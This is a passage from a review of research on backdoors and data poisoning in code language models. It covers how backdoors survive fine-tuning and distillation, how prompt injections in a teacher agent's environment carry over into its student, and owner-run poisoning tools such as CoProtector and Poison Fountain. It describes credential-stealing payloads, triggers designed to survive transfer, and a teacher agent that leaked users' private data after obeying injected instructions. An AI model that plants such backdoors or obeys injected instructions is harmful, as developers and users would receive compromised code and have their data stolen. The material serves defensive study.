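It is still unclear whether some larger constant number of poisoned documents would be enough. With 50,000 of them and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.6 per cent of requests in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. The larger models were also trained on more clean text, so the poisoned share of the data fell from 0.07 to 0.01 per cent. The success rate varied even though the number of poisoned documents stayed the same, and it did not fall steadily as their share fell. Each model was trained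 only once, and results vary too much between runs for these three to settle the question.

### Downloaded models

An attacker who publishes a model can make the backdoor as strong as they like before anyone downloads it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested how much of the backdoor remains after a developer trains such a model further for their own purposes. They used three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in the code or task text that the agent reads, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker.

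To simulate an unsuspecting developer, the researchers then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks, then trained them for 150 steps with reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs at each point.

| Model | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
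| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest largely in place. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the rate at which it activated the backdoor in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 inputs, so the increase could be due to chance.

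Reinforcement learning does little to remove the backdoor. The developer's tasks don't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't produce the payload during training and can't be penalised for it. Even if it did produce the payload, a reward for solving the task would not penalise a theft that leaves the solution intact. Boisvert and colleagues tested an agent that handles customer requests and found that three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised its success at ordinary work from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. Attackers can also use reinforcement learning themselves. Syros and colleagues implanted backdoors in coding agents by fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to repair the agents' ordinary performance, and report attack success rates of up to 96.2 per cent.

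More fine-tuning helps, but the choice of data seems to matter more than the number of steps. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same records, and the attack success rate fell only from 20 to 17 per cent. From about that point, a further 3,100 steps on records the model had not seen lowered the rate to 2 per cent. The new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. The researchers did not establish whether the model remained useful afterwards.

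The 20 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the sets for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing partly overlapped. The attack still succeeded after fine-tuning on 40 per cent of inputs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter one. Conditions may be closer to this earlier version when an attacker and a developer use the same public collection of programming tasks.

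Clean fine-tuning hardly worked in the experiments of Boisvert and colleagues. They planted backdoors in models for web browsing and for customer service, trained them on thousands of clean examples, and still measured attack success rates of 100 per cent and above 90 per cent. For the customer-service agent, the clean data may have differed too much from the test, since only 70 of up to 5,000 examples came from the airline tasks used in the test. That would not explain the result for the web agent, whose clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. More likely, these backdoors were stronger to begin with, because 25 to 50 per cent of the original training data was poisoned.

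A developer may also notice such a model because it has become worse at repairing software. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of software repairs before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, and 6.7 per cent afterwards. The developer's training did not restore the lost ability. The two smaller models had solved none of the repairs before, so their scores could not fall.

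### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain survival through fine-tuning by two properties of the supplied model. Let L_b(θ) be the backdoor loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the payload on triggered inputs. A strong backdoor has a low loss. The developer knows nothing of L_b and takes steps that reduce the loss on clean data. With learning rate η and clean gradient g_c, one step changes the weights from θ to

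θ′ = θ − η · g_c

If g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, a first-order approximation gives the backdoor loss after the step:

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · (g_b · g_c)

The first term is the strength of the backdoor before the step. The product g_b · g_c measures whether the clean data and the backdoor push the weights in similar directions. If the product is positive, the developer's step accidentally strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the backdoor's strength does not change to first order.

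In an invented example, the backdoor loss starts at 0.1, so the model gives the payload a probability of about e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a gradient inner product of −2, each step adds 0.02 to the loss. If nothing else changed, the loss would reach 2.1 after 100 steps and the probability would fall to 12 per cent. With an inner product of −0.2, the loss would reach only 0.3 and the probability would be 74 per cent. A weaker backdoor with an initial loss of 1 would end at 5 per cent if the inner product were −2.

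The researchers define strength as −log(L_b + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, and gradient compatibility as (g_b · g_c)/‖g_b‖. The three models as supplied had these values:

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

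Of the three models, the one with the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility kept the most of its backdoor. All three started with an attack success rate of 100 per cent, so that rate could not be used to predict which backdoor would last.

Three models are too few to prove the point, so the researchers also made many variants of a single backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23 per cent of triggered inputs after fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95 per cent. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility. The approximation describes one small step, but both gradients change over 3,000 steps, so it cannot predict a whole training run. It also does not cover reinforcement learning. An attacker can make the backdoor last longer by preparing it with the developer's later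 training in mind. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the final success rate from 20 to 76 per cent.

### When a teacher records an attack on itself

The other route begins with a model's outputs. Developers often record the steps a strong teacher agent takes to carry out tasks, then fine-tune a smaller student on the records. An outsider can corrupt these records even if the teacher has no backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tool results that a teacher read while collecting records. Such a prompt injection normally affects one session, but when the teacher obeyed and sent a user's private information to an outside server, the record of this became an example for the student to imitate.

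In the customer-service test, 200 of the 4,000 training examples contained the attack. In the web test, 1,242 of about 54,000 did, even though the researchers had other models label the records and discard the poor ones. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which the hidden instructions made the students leak information from 17 to 100 per cent in the customer-service test and from 41 to 91.7 per cent in the web test. The students also became much better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer would have seen only an improvement.

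The study shows that students became more likely to follow one particular injection, but it does not quite show a backdoor, because the text in the final test still contained the instructions along with the trigger. The baseline may also make the attack look more effective than it was. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed only 0.6 per cent of its ordinary tasks, and an agent that can hardly use a website may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. A student trained on clean records would have been a better comparison.

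A small number of poisoned records can be enough to plant a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned records directly into the customer-service data, 40 had no effect and 80 produced the payload in 1 per cent of tasks, but 100 produced it in 97 per cent. The teacher models in this study worked on shops, airline bookings and websites. A coding agent that collects its records in public repositories is exposed in the same way, because it reads files and documentation written by strangers, but the study did not measure how often such a teacher would follow instructions planted in them.

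### Traits that pass through unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported that a teacher model's outputs can carry a trait that no reader would find in them. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences, and a student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues summarise the main condition in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026): traits got past filters on the data, but only when the teacher and the student shared a base model.

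A short calculation suggests why the base model matters. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ to them. Let J be the matrix that describes how the output for some input changes with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

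Δ = η · JᵀJδ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

δ · Δ = η · ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, provided that δ affects the output at all. A student built on another base model has a different J, so the same imitation need not bring it any closer to the trait. Real students usually see sampled text and not the full output, so they follow a noisier version of this step.

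Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. If that is right, developers who retrain all the weights face less risk. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so those results can't show whether LoRA is the cause. Other researchers have found the effect in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

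### Backdoors in distillation

A backdoor is less suited to this kind of transfer than an obsession with cats, because a well-made backdoor hardly changes the teacher's outputs when the trigger is absent. A student that never sees the trigger therefore has almost no trace of the backdoor to imitate. The same loss of rare patterns causes model collapse.

Mansurov and colleagues tested this with teachers that refused nearly every request containing a trigger. Their students trained on either the teacher's text or its probabilities for every possible next token. The training material was either number sequences or answers to ordinary requests. The table shows how often each student refused triggered requests, for the most successful of four triggers. Without distillation, the students refused 0 to 1.5 per cent of triggered requests.

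| Student | Text, numbers | Text, answers | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Very little of the backdoor passed to the student through the teacher's text, but much of it passed through the teacher's probabilities for ordinary answers. Suppose one word of a trigger raises the teacher's probability of refusing from almost zero to 1 per cent. A sample of 100 answers would contain about one refusal, while the probabilities would include the raised value all 100 times. Developers can usually obtain full probabilities only by running the teacher themselves, so the danger is greatest with downloaded teachers.

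The most successful trigger combined several words that are common on their own. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) introduced such triggers in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* after finding that earlier backdoors mostly did not transfer to the student model. Each word appears often in normal distillation data and passes a little of the backdoor to the student, while the full combination is rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden. They demonstrated the transfer in four model families, with backdoors that either disabled the model's safeguards or changed the content of its answers.

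Broad knowledge passed on more easily than a backdoor. In a control experiment, Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and then trained the smallest Qwen student on that teacher's number sequences. The student scored 56.3 per cent on ARC-Challenge, against 47.4 per cent when the numbers came from a teacher without this training. The student was smaller than its teacher, so some properties seem to pass on without a shared base model. Models from one family may be similar enough, especially if their developers used distillation to make the small ones.

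Distillation becomes much more dangerous when the training data includes triggered prompts, because the teacher then writes out the payload. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, distilled backdoored teachers from three families into smaller students, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a rare trigger. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the students produced the payload, a fixed refusal, in 95 to 97 per cent of triggered tests. When it was at random positions, the rate was 16 per cent for Qwen, 47 per cent for Llama and 79 per cent for Gemma. When the data contained no triggered prompts, the students responded to the trigger no more than to other strings.

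The researchers also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor almost as well as before, so their result is closer to ordinary data poisoning than to inheritance. The Qwen student, which has only half a billion parameters, needed the teacher to learn it.

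A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. When a prompt ended with an odd two-letter string that was not the trigger, the Qwen teachers refused for 99 per cent of the strings, but their students refused for only 44 per cent. The Gemma teachers often responded to the trigger in the middle of a prompt, but their students responded mainly when it was at the end. A developer who finds the teacher's trigger and tests the student with it in the wrong place may conclude that the student is clean.

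### Distilling a code model

The payloads in these distillation experiments were refusals, disabled safeguards and changed content, not insecure code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) deals with code but covers natural backdoors, which are input patterns that act like triggers although nobody planted them. It describes searching for such triggers in a distilled model and then testing whether they also work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This method can show whether two models share a weakness, but not whether a planted backdoor passes from teacher to student.

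The results for rare triggers probably make code distillation look safer than it is. If the trigger is something programmers write anyway, such as a common import line, a developer's own prompts will contain it without the attacker having to add it. In a hypothetical set of 3,000 programming tasks, 5 per cent use the library that line imports, and the backdoored teacher writes the insecure line in 84 per cent of those. The student's training data then contains 126 insecure answers, all in situations the attacker chose. Cotroneo and colleagues planted flaws in small models with only 20 such examples, though in a much smaller dataset.

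Targeted poisoning without a trigger should spread to the next model even more easily than poisoning that needs one, because the teacher model makes the error whenever the targeted situation comes up, and its insecure answers can still pass the next developer's tests.

### Measured survival by route

The rates in the table come from different payloads, models and tests, so they are more useful for seeing the range within each route than for ranking the routes. The figures for finished agents count commands the model issued, not damage done.

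| Route | What the next developer controls | Measured survival |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining corpus, then clean post-training (Hu and colleagues) | Post-training data and rewards | In the 4-billion model, 50.9% of attempts with a company path and 1.8% with a rare string |
| Downloaded coding model with a backdoor (Zhan and colleagues) | All training after the download | From 100% to 7–20% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
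| Downloaded web or customer-service model with a backdoor (Boisvert and colleagues) | All training after the download | 100% (web) and above 90% (customer service) after clean fine-tuning |
| Teacher's records from a manipulated environment (Boisvert and colleagues) | Student, teacher and selection of records | 91.7–100%, against 17–41% before fine-tuning |
| Teacher's text, without deliberately triggered prompts (Mansurov and colleagues) | Student, prompts and selection of answers | 0–3% |
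| Teacher's probabilities for ordinary answers, without deliberately triggered prompts (Mansurov and colleagues) | Student and prompts | 19–85.5% |
| Teacher's text and probabilities, with 5% triggered prompts (Sumit and colleagues) | Student and, in part, prompts | 95–97% with the trigger at the end, 16–79% at random places |

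## Tools with which owners poison models trained on their code

Some owners of code and websites poison their own material because they object to companies training on it. They use methods similar to those of attackers, but for different aims. Some want crawlers to stay away, some want proof that a company used their work, and some want to make AI models worse. A tool that suits one of these aims can be useless for another.

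### Poisoned repositories

After GitHub released Copilot, *CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2021) proposed a tool that adds poisoned files to public repositories. The tool also adds a notice about the poison for crawlers and readers, so that crawlers that respect the notice skip the repository. Owners can also post the notice without adding any poison, which takes little effort and helps hide which repositories are poisoned.

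CoProtector's untargeted poison consists of altered copies of the owner's functions and their comments. It has four transformations:

- Code corrupting replaces the names in a function with random words but keeps the structure.
- Code splicing replaces statements with others of the same type from elsewhere in the repository, so the function looks normal but does something different.
- Code renaming also uses random names, but gives each variable the same new name throughout.
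- Comment reversal swaps a word in the comment for its opposite, such as "delete" for "save".

The researchers tested these on three small models, which generated, searched for or summarised code. They started with 394,471 Java functions and added poisoned functions equal to between 0.1 and 100 per cent of that number. The rates refer to functions, not repositories, and at 100 per cent half of the final training set is poison. The table shows the fall in the search model's score, which depends on how high the right function appears in the results.

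| Transformation | Loss with 10% added | Loss with 100% added |
|---|---|---|
| Code corrupting | 7.3% | 23.4% |
| Code splicing | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| Code renaming | 3.1% | 13.9% |
| Comment reversal | 3.6% | 27.3% |

The figures for 100 per cent are not entirely reliable, because elsewhere in the paper Sun and colleagues name code corrupting as the most harmful method for this model and report a fall from 0.378 to 0.281, about 26 per cent. The score for similarity between the code generator's answers and the reference answers also fell, from 0.193 to 0.147 under code renaming.

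The experiment probably exaggerates a company's reason to respect the notice. The researchers added only poison, whereas a real protected repository also contains good code, which a company would lose by skipping the repository.

### Testing a model for a planted mark

CoProtector can also plant a mark, which is a backdoor with a harmless payload. It puts distinctive words or statements into a function and its comment, so that a model trained on them learns to produce one of them, the payload, when another, the trigger, appears in its input. To check a suspected model, the owner sends it prompts with and without the trigger and compares how often the payload appears in the outputs. The owner then uses a t-test to estimate how likely such a difference would be if the model had no backdoor.

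In an invented example, the mark appears in 30 of 100 answers with the trigger and 5 of 100 without it. The difference is 0.25, and its standard error is

√(0.3 · 0.7/100 + 0.05 · 0.95/100) ≈ 0.051

so t is about 4.9. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in far fewer than one in 1,000 tests. With only 10 prompts of each kind, and 3 marks against none, t is about 2 and the probability about 7 per cent, which misses the usual 5 per cent standard.

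At poison rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent, Sun and colleagues could detect the mark in all three models within 500 queries, and often within 10. At 50 and 100 per cent, the test worked poorly on the code generator, because the model had begun to produce the mark without the trigger. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the mark reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.5 per cent. An owner can therefore get evidence from a few marked files, even when they are too few to deter anyone. A positive test does not show whether the company took the files from the owner's repository or from somebody else's copy.

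### Poison in code that still works

CoProtector seems to do much less damage to a newer model. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on 100,000 Java functions and found that CoProtector's three code transformations had a noticeable effect only when they poisoned the whole dataset. Comment reversal had no significant effect at any poisoning rate. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-Coder had already learned to program in pretraining, while two of the three models in the CoProtector study were trained from scratch. Almost none of the altered code compiled, so a company could remove most of it by automatically checking whether it compiles.

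The researchers' own tool, FunPoison, inserts short statements that run but don't affect the program's results. It takes them from real programs, repairs them so that they compile, and rejects any that could interfere with other code. The Java library Apache Commons Lang still passed all 57,764 of its tests after the researchers altered 191 of its 1,908 functions.

Fine-tuning on clean code raised the model's pass rate on 164 Java problems from 31 to 38 per cent. When 10 per cent of the functions contained the inserted statements, fine-tuning lowered the rate to 20 per cent. As a control, the researchers put the same statements into branches that never run, again in 10 per cent of the functions, and the pass rate was 38 per cent. The harm therefore came from putting the statements in code that runs. Answers with traces of the statements nearly always failed, but this is weaker evidence because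 four fifths of all answers failed. A larger model, CodeLlama-7B, passed 31 per cent of the problems after clean fine-tuning and 23 per cent after poisoned fine-tuning.

A company that tests its model after fine-tuning would notice such a drop and return to the earlier version. It would have wasted the money it spent on training, which may be all the owner wants. But the result applies only to fine-tuning on Java code, and Xiao and colleagues leave open whether it extends to pretraining. One owner's code can easily make up 10 per cent of a fine-tuning set, but reaching that share of a pretraining corpus would take an enormous number of owners.

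### Unlearnable code

Another approach changes data so that a model can fit it without learning anything useful. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes the image version, called unlearnable examples, as pictures with changes that people cannot see. In one common method, the owner chooses a small change δ to each example x that makes the training loss as low as possible:

min over θ, min over δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

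where θ stands for the model's weights and y for the right answer. Low loss sounds like good training, but it can mean that there is nothing left to learn. If the change lets the model give the right answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01 and training barely moves the weights. The model has learned to recognise the change and not the subject of the picture.

Ji and colleagues applied the idea to programs in 2022. Pixels can be changed invisibly, but a programmer can read every character of code, so the owner has to choose between different ways of writing the same program. Suppose someone writes all their sorting functions with the same unusual but valid loop. A model trained to label functions by purpose could learn to recognise sorting by the loop alone, and would then fail on sorting functions written by anyone else.

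Research on images suggests that this protection may not work well on current models. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) found that pretrained models learned from the images despite the planted patterns, because they could already recognise what the images showed. Developers who fine-tune code models usually start from pretrained weights too. Adversarial training also defeats ordinary unlearnable noise, although *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu et al., 2022) proposed a kind designed to withstand it.

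### Watermarks without damage

An owner who wants evidence that a model was trained on their code, without harming the model, can use a watermark. CoProtector's watermark is fairly easy to spot because it adds code that does not belong. *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead uses choices that programmers make anyway, such as `a += 1` or `a = a + 1`, and `[]` or `list()` for an empty list. The owner rewrites parts of the dataset so that two such choices appear together unusually often. A model trained on the dataset learns to follow one with the other, and the owner can check for this pattern with a t-test.

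This is technically a backdoor, with one choice as the trigger and the other as the payload, but unlike in a malicious backdoor, the payload is correct code. Anyone who discovers the trigger can make the model write an equivalent line, but not an insecure one.

CodeMark lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 0.6 per cent on one measure and 0.1 per cent on another. In a study with 22 programmers, participants found its marks much harder to notice than CoProtector's, even when they knew how the method worked. Most of the watermarks survived when marked code made up only 20 per cent of the training set. Two general methods for detecting poison failed to remove them, but researchers have since built DeCoMa, a more specialised detector. *PuzzleMark* (2026), which presents a later watermark, names DeCoMa as the only detection method designed for marks in code datasets.

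### Nightshade and the removal of image poison

Nightshade, a tool for artists, made the idea of poisoning one's own work widely known. It makes small changes to images so that a model trained on them draws the wrong thing for a particular prompt. In a study of online opposition to AI, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a prompt in the image model Stable Diffusion XL. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. Its developers hoped such tools would encourage companies to negotiate licences for training data (*Nightshade*, 2023).

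Other researchers have since built a system called LightShed to undo the changes. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, LightShed estimates the change that Nightshade made and subtracts it. If the protected image is x + δ and the estimate is δ̂, the result is

x + δ − δ̂

so all that remains of the protection is the error in the estimate. Simpler processing can defeat Glaze, a sister tool that protects an artist's style. The researchers behind *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) used a method that includes enlarging the image with another model, and an updated version of Glaze did not resist it any better. They did not test Nightshade.

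An artist has to choose the protection before publishing an image, but a company that copies the image can wait for a better tool to remove that protection. Anyone who has already collected protected code can do the same.

### Faulty code for crawlers

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and text for AI crawlers. Website owners can pass its output to crawlers that visit their sites. The Register's *AI industry insiders launch site to poison the data that feeds them* first reported on it on 11 January 2026. According to Futurism, an insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project's aim is broader than protecting its users' work. It describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and declares on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

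Zhang and colleagues ran faulty code from the Poison Fountain service through public code filters. They also checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect in 66.5 per cent of the code files. Of all the code files in the sample, 57.9 per cent misused a real library function and 56.7 per cent had broken logic. One file, for example, handled its data correctly except that it wrote an empty value exactly when there was something to write. Among the text documents, 69.6 per cent had a defect, and 41.8 per cent stated an invented fact.

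The project seems to depend heavily on one person. On its Reddit forum, the developer had written 53.6 per cent of the posts with a known author by June 2026 and had announced 11 new versions since February. Because the service generates its output centrally, each new version reaches every participating website at once.

Miasma is a separate program that website owners run themselves. It serves crawlers Poison Fountain's material and links that lead back to more of it. Its developer presents it as a way to fight back against companies that are "already stealing your work". Zhang and colleagues did not test Miasma separately because its poison comes from Poison Fountain.

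### Mazes that waste a crawler's time

Tarpits are designed mainly to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, generates an endless series of linked pages and sends them slowly. It builds the text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the words just before it, so phrases sound natural but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine produces pages that contain titles, strings of words and links but no article. AI Labyrinth is a tarpit from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and handles much of their traffic.

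Zhang and colleagues measured how much work Iocaine makes for a crawler by running one on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests. A crawler that limits the number of pages it fetches per site would waste far fewer requests.

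Tarpits are usually poor at poisoning. Between 0 and 6.7 per cent of the pages from the tarpits Nepenthes and Iocaine passed three sets of public filters for web text. But 69.1 per cent of the archived pages from a blogger's tarpit passed the filters of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. The researchers rebuilt that tarpit's page layout and filled it with their own meaningless text. A small change in formatting cut the share of pages that passed the same filters from 91.9 to 16.4 per cent, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions.

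### Whether crawlers ignore refusals

The case for poisoning websites depends on crawlers ignoring owners who refuse them access, the poison reaching training data and surviving filtering, the poisoned data damaging the model, and companies then changing their conduct. If any of these does not happen, an owner may still waste a crawler's time but will not change how companies behave.

By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. Website owners can also refuse crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers are supposed to read first. Miasma's developer claims that companies scrape every public website, but offers no measurements. The CoProtector paper complains more specifically that GitHub trained Copilot on public repositories regardless of their licences. That is evidence that GitHub disregarded licence terms, although most of those licences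 did not mention training.

The pages that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, the public web archive, came from tools that had not refused its crawler, so they are not evidence that it ignores refusals. Nepenthes lets crawlers into its maze by default, and Poison Fountain returns generated content even when a crawler asks for robots.txt, the file a site uses to tell crawlers to stay out. Another site they examined did block AI crawlers, and the archive contained none of its poison. Companies' own crawlers may behave differently, but the companies do not publish what those crawlers collect.

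### Whether the poison reaches training data

Some poison has reached Common Crawl, the archive that many developers get their data from. Zhang and colleagues identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of those addresses.

| Source | Times archived | Different documents |
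|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| Blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

All three successful sources belonged to the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive. The list would not have included owners who use these tools without telling anyone, so the true number of documents may be higher.

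The researchers also found one Nepenthes page in a finished training dataset, FineWeb, after searching two parts of it with more than 443 million documents. They had expected about one, because the archive had stored 34 Nepenthes pages in the part that contained it, and their copy of FineWeb's filters let through 3 per cent of such pages.

StarCoder2's filters let through 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, but this rate applies only if somebody uploads the code to a repository. StarCoder2's developers took files from repositories, while Poison Fountain puts its code on web pages. When Poison Fountain's text documents were tested on three sets of filters for web data, 50.8 per cent passed the first, 13 per cent passed the second and 0.1 per cent passed the third. The filters removed most of these documents because they looked like technical documentation, and removed even more of the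 genuine documentation for the same reason.

All of these filters are public. Companies may use stricter ones, and some run code or have another model rewrite web pages before training.

### Whether the poison damages models

No one in these studies trained a model on Poison Fountain's output. The closest evidence comes from FunPoison and CoProtector, where the poison made up roughly a tenth of the training data. The 14 archived documents are far fewer than the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Even that comparison is too favorable to Poison Fountain, because its varied errors compete with correct code, while a backdoor's rare trigger does not.

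In an invented example, a corpus contains 10 million files, of which 5 per cent already have faults. Someone adds 10,000 files from a service whose faulty share is 66.5 per cent. The new share of faulty files is

(500,000 + 6,650) / 10,010,000 ≈ 5.06 per cent

The difference would hardly affect a model trained on this corpus. Adding a million such files would raise the share to 10.6 per cent, but that would be a much larger effort than any Zhang and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests should also correct some of the broken logic, though it would correct fewer of the errors that the tests miss.

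Two well-known hoaxes show that search tools can spread a false page, but not that anyone poisoned a model's weights. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that Reddit users got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary changed once the hoax came to light, which also suggests that the claim came from search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays the story of a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating contest on a personal website and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. That is too fast for a new round of training, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search.

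### Whether companies change their conduct

If poison does harm models, a company can accept the harm, pay for better filters or pay the owners for clean data. It will pay the owners only if that is the cheapest option. In the *Poison Fountain* thread on the forum Hacker News, one commenter describes poisoning as a way to get companies to pay, since those that pay get real data and those that steal get poison. Another replies that Poison Fountain's website does not read like that. The project's stated aim is to damage AI, so a company cannot settle the dispute by buying a licence.

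Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that he expects companies to tolerate some poison on Reddit because they want examples of how people really write. Filtering may also be easy when the poisoning tools are public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch the forums where users disclose poisoned sites, since all three archived sources appeared there.

Whether avoidance counts as success depends on what the owner wants. Owners who put CoProtector notices on their repositories get what they asked for if a company skips them all, and this protects even the repositories that carry the notice but contain no poison. A company that skips every Poison Fountain site avoids the damage the project is meant to cause, though the website owners may still be pleased to see the crawler leave.

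### Harm to people outside the dispute

Critics argue that poisoning may harm people who took nothing from the code's owner. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points to hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose specialised models often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Developers of open models are similarly exposed if they rely on public datasets and cannot afford the filtering that a large company can. Users of these models may then receive faulty code.

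Supporters can reply that ordinary public code is already full of mistakes, and that developers who train on unchecked material are responsible for checking it. This argument is stronger when a repository has a clear notice than when the poison looks like an ordinary page. Sun and colleagues wrote in the CoProtector paper that without notices, their poisoned repositories would amount to an immoral attack on all code models. But a notice can get lost if someone copies a single file into another project or an archive stores the file without the README, and the next developer then has no way of knowing that the code is poisoned.

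The risk to programmers who copy code directly varies between tools. FunPoison's altered functions still work, but they contain pointless statements that someone has to read and maintain. CoProtector keeps its poison in separate files and warns readers not to run them. Poison Fountain's output goes to crawlers rather than ordinary visitors, but it becomes a hazard to people if someone uploads it to a public repository.

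### Consent and copyright

Much public code has a copyleft licence, which lets anyone use and change it as long as they release derived software under the same licence. Sun and colleagues argue that training a closed commercial model on such code goes against the wishes of the people who wrote it, and is unethical even if it is legal. They also point out that Copilot sometimes reproduced licensed code exactly. But programmers who choose a permissive licence have allowed very broad reuse, and people dispute whether a trained model is a derived work at all. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 report that a judge had dismissed most of the claims in a lawsuit over Copilot.

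A maintainer who poisons a large project also uses the work of contributors who never agreed to this, some of whom may be happy for models to learn from their code. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise against using FunPoison by default in collaborative open-source projects. They recommend public notices and a clean copy for anyone with permission to train. CoProtector's plan also includes repositories filled entirely with poison, made from other people's permissively licensed code. The licences probably allow this, but those programmers did not explicitly agree to it, just as Copilot's unwilling contributors did not explicitly agree to training.

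### Legal exposure

A watermark carries the least legal risk because it leaves the code correct. It can help an owner prove that a company used the marked data, but the owner still has to show that the use was unlawful.

Owners who add faulty code can argue that they only published files on their own site or in their own repository, and that nobody had to copy them. A visible notice strengthens that defence, though intent to cause damage weakens it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit code or information and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. It is unclear whether this covers a faulty page sent in response to a crawler's request, or whether a less accurate model counts as a damaged computer. But a project that openly says it wants to cause damage would find it hard to claim that the harm was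 accidental. Uploading deliberately faulty code to a hosting service may also break that service's rules.

A company would have trouble proving its case too. It would have to show that particular files made its model worse, even though the model learned from millions of files, many of which contain honest mistakes. Poison Fountain makes this harder by generating new text for nearly every request. Investigators therefore cannot search a corpus for known copies and have to rely on records of what the crawler visited. Those records could also show whether the crawler ignored a refusal.

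## What adversarial training is and what it does for code models

Adversarial training is one proposed remedy for poisoned code, although its original purpose is to protect trained models from adversarial examples. The developer alters training inputs in the ways that most mislead the model, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway.

### The min–max objective

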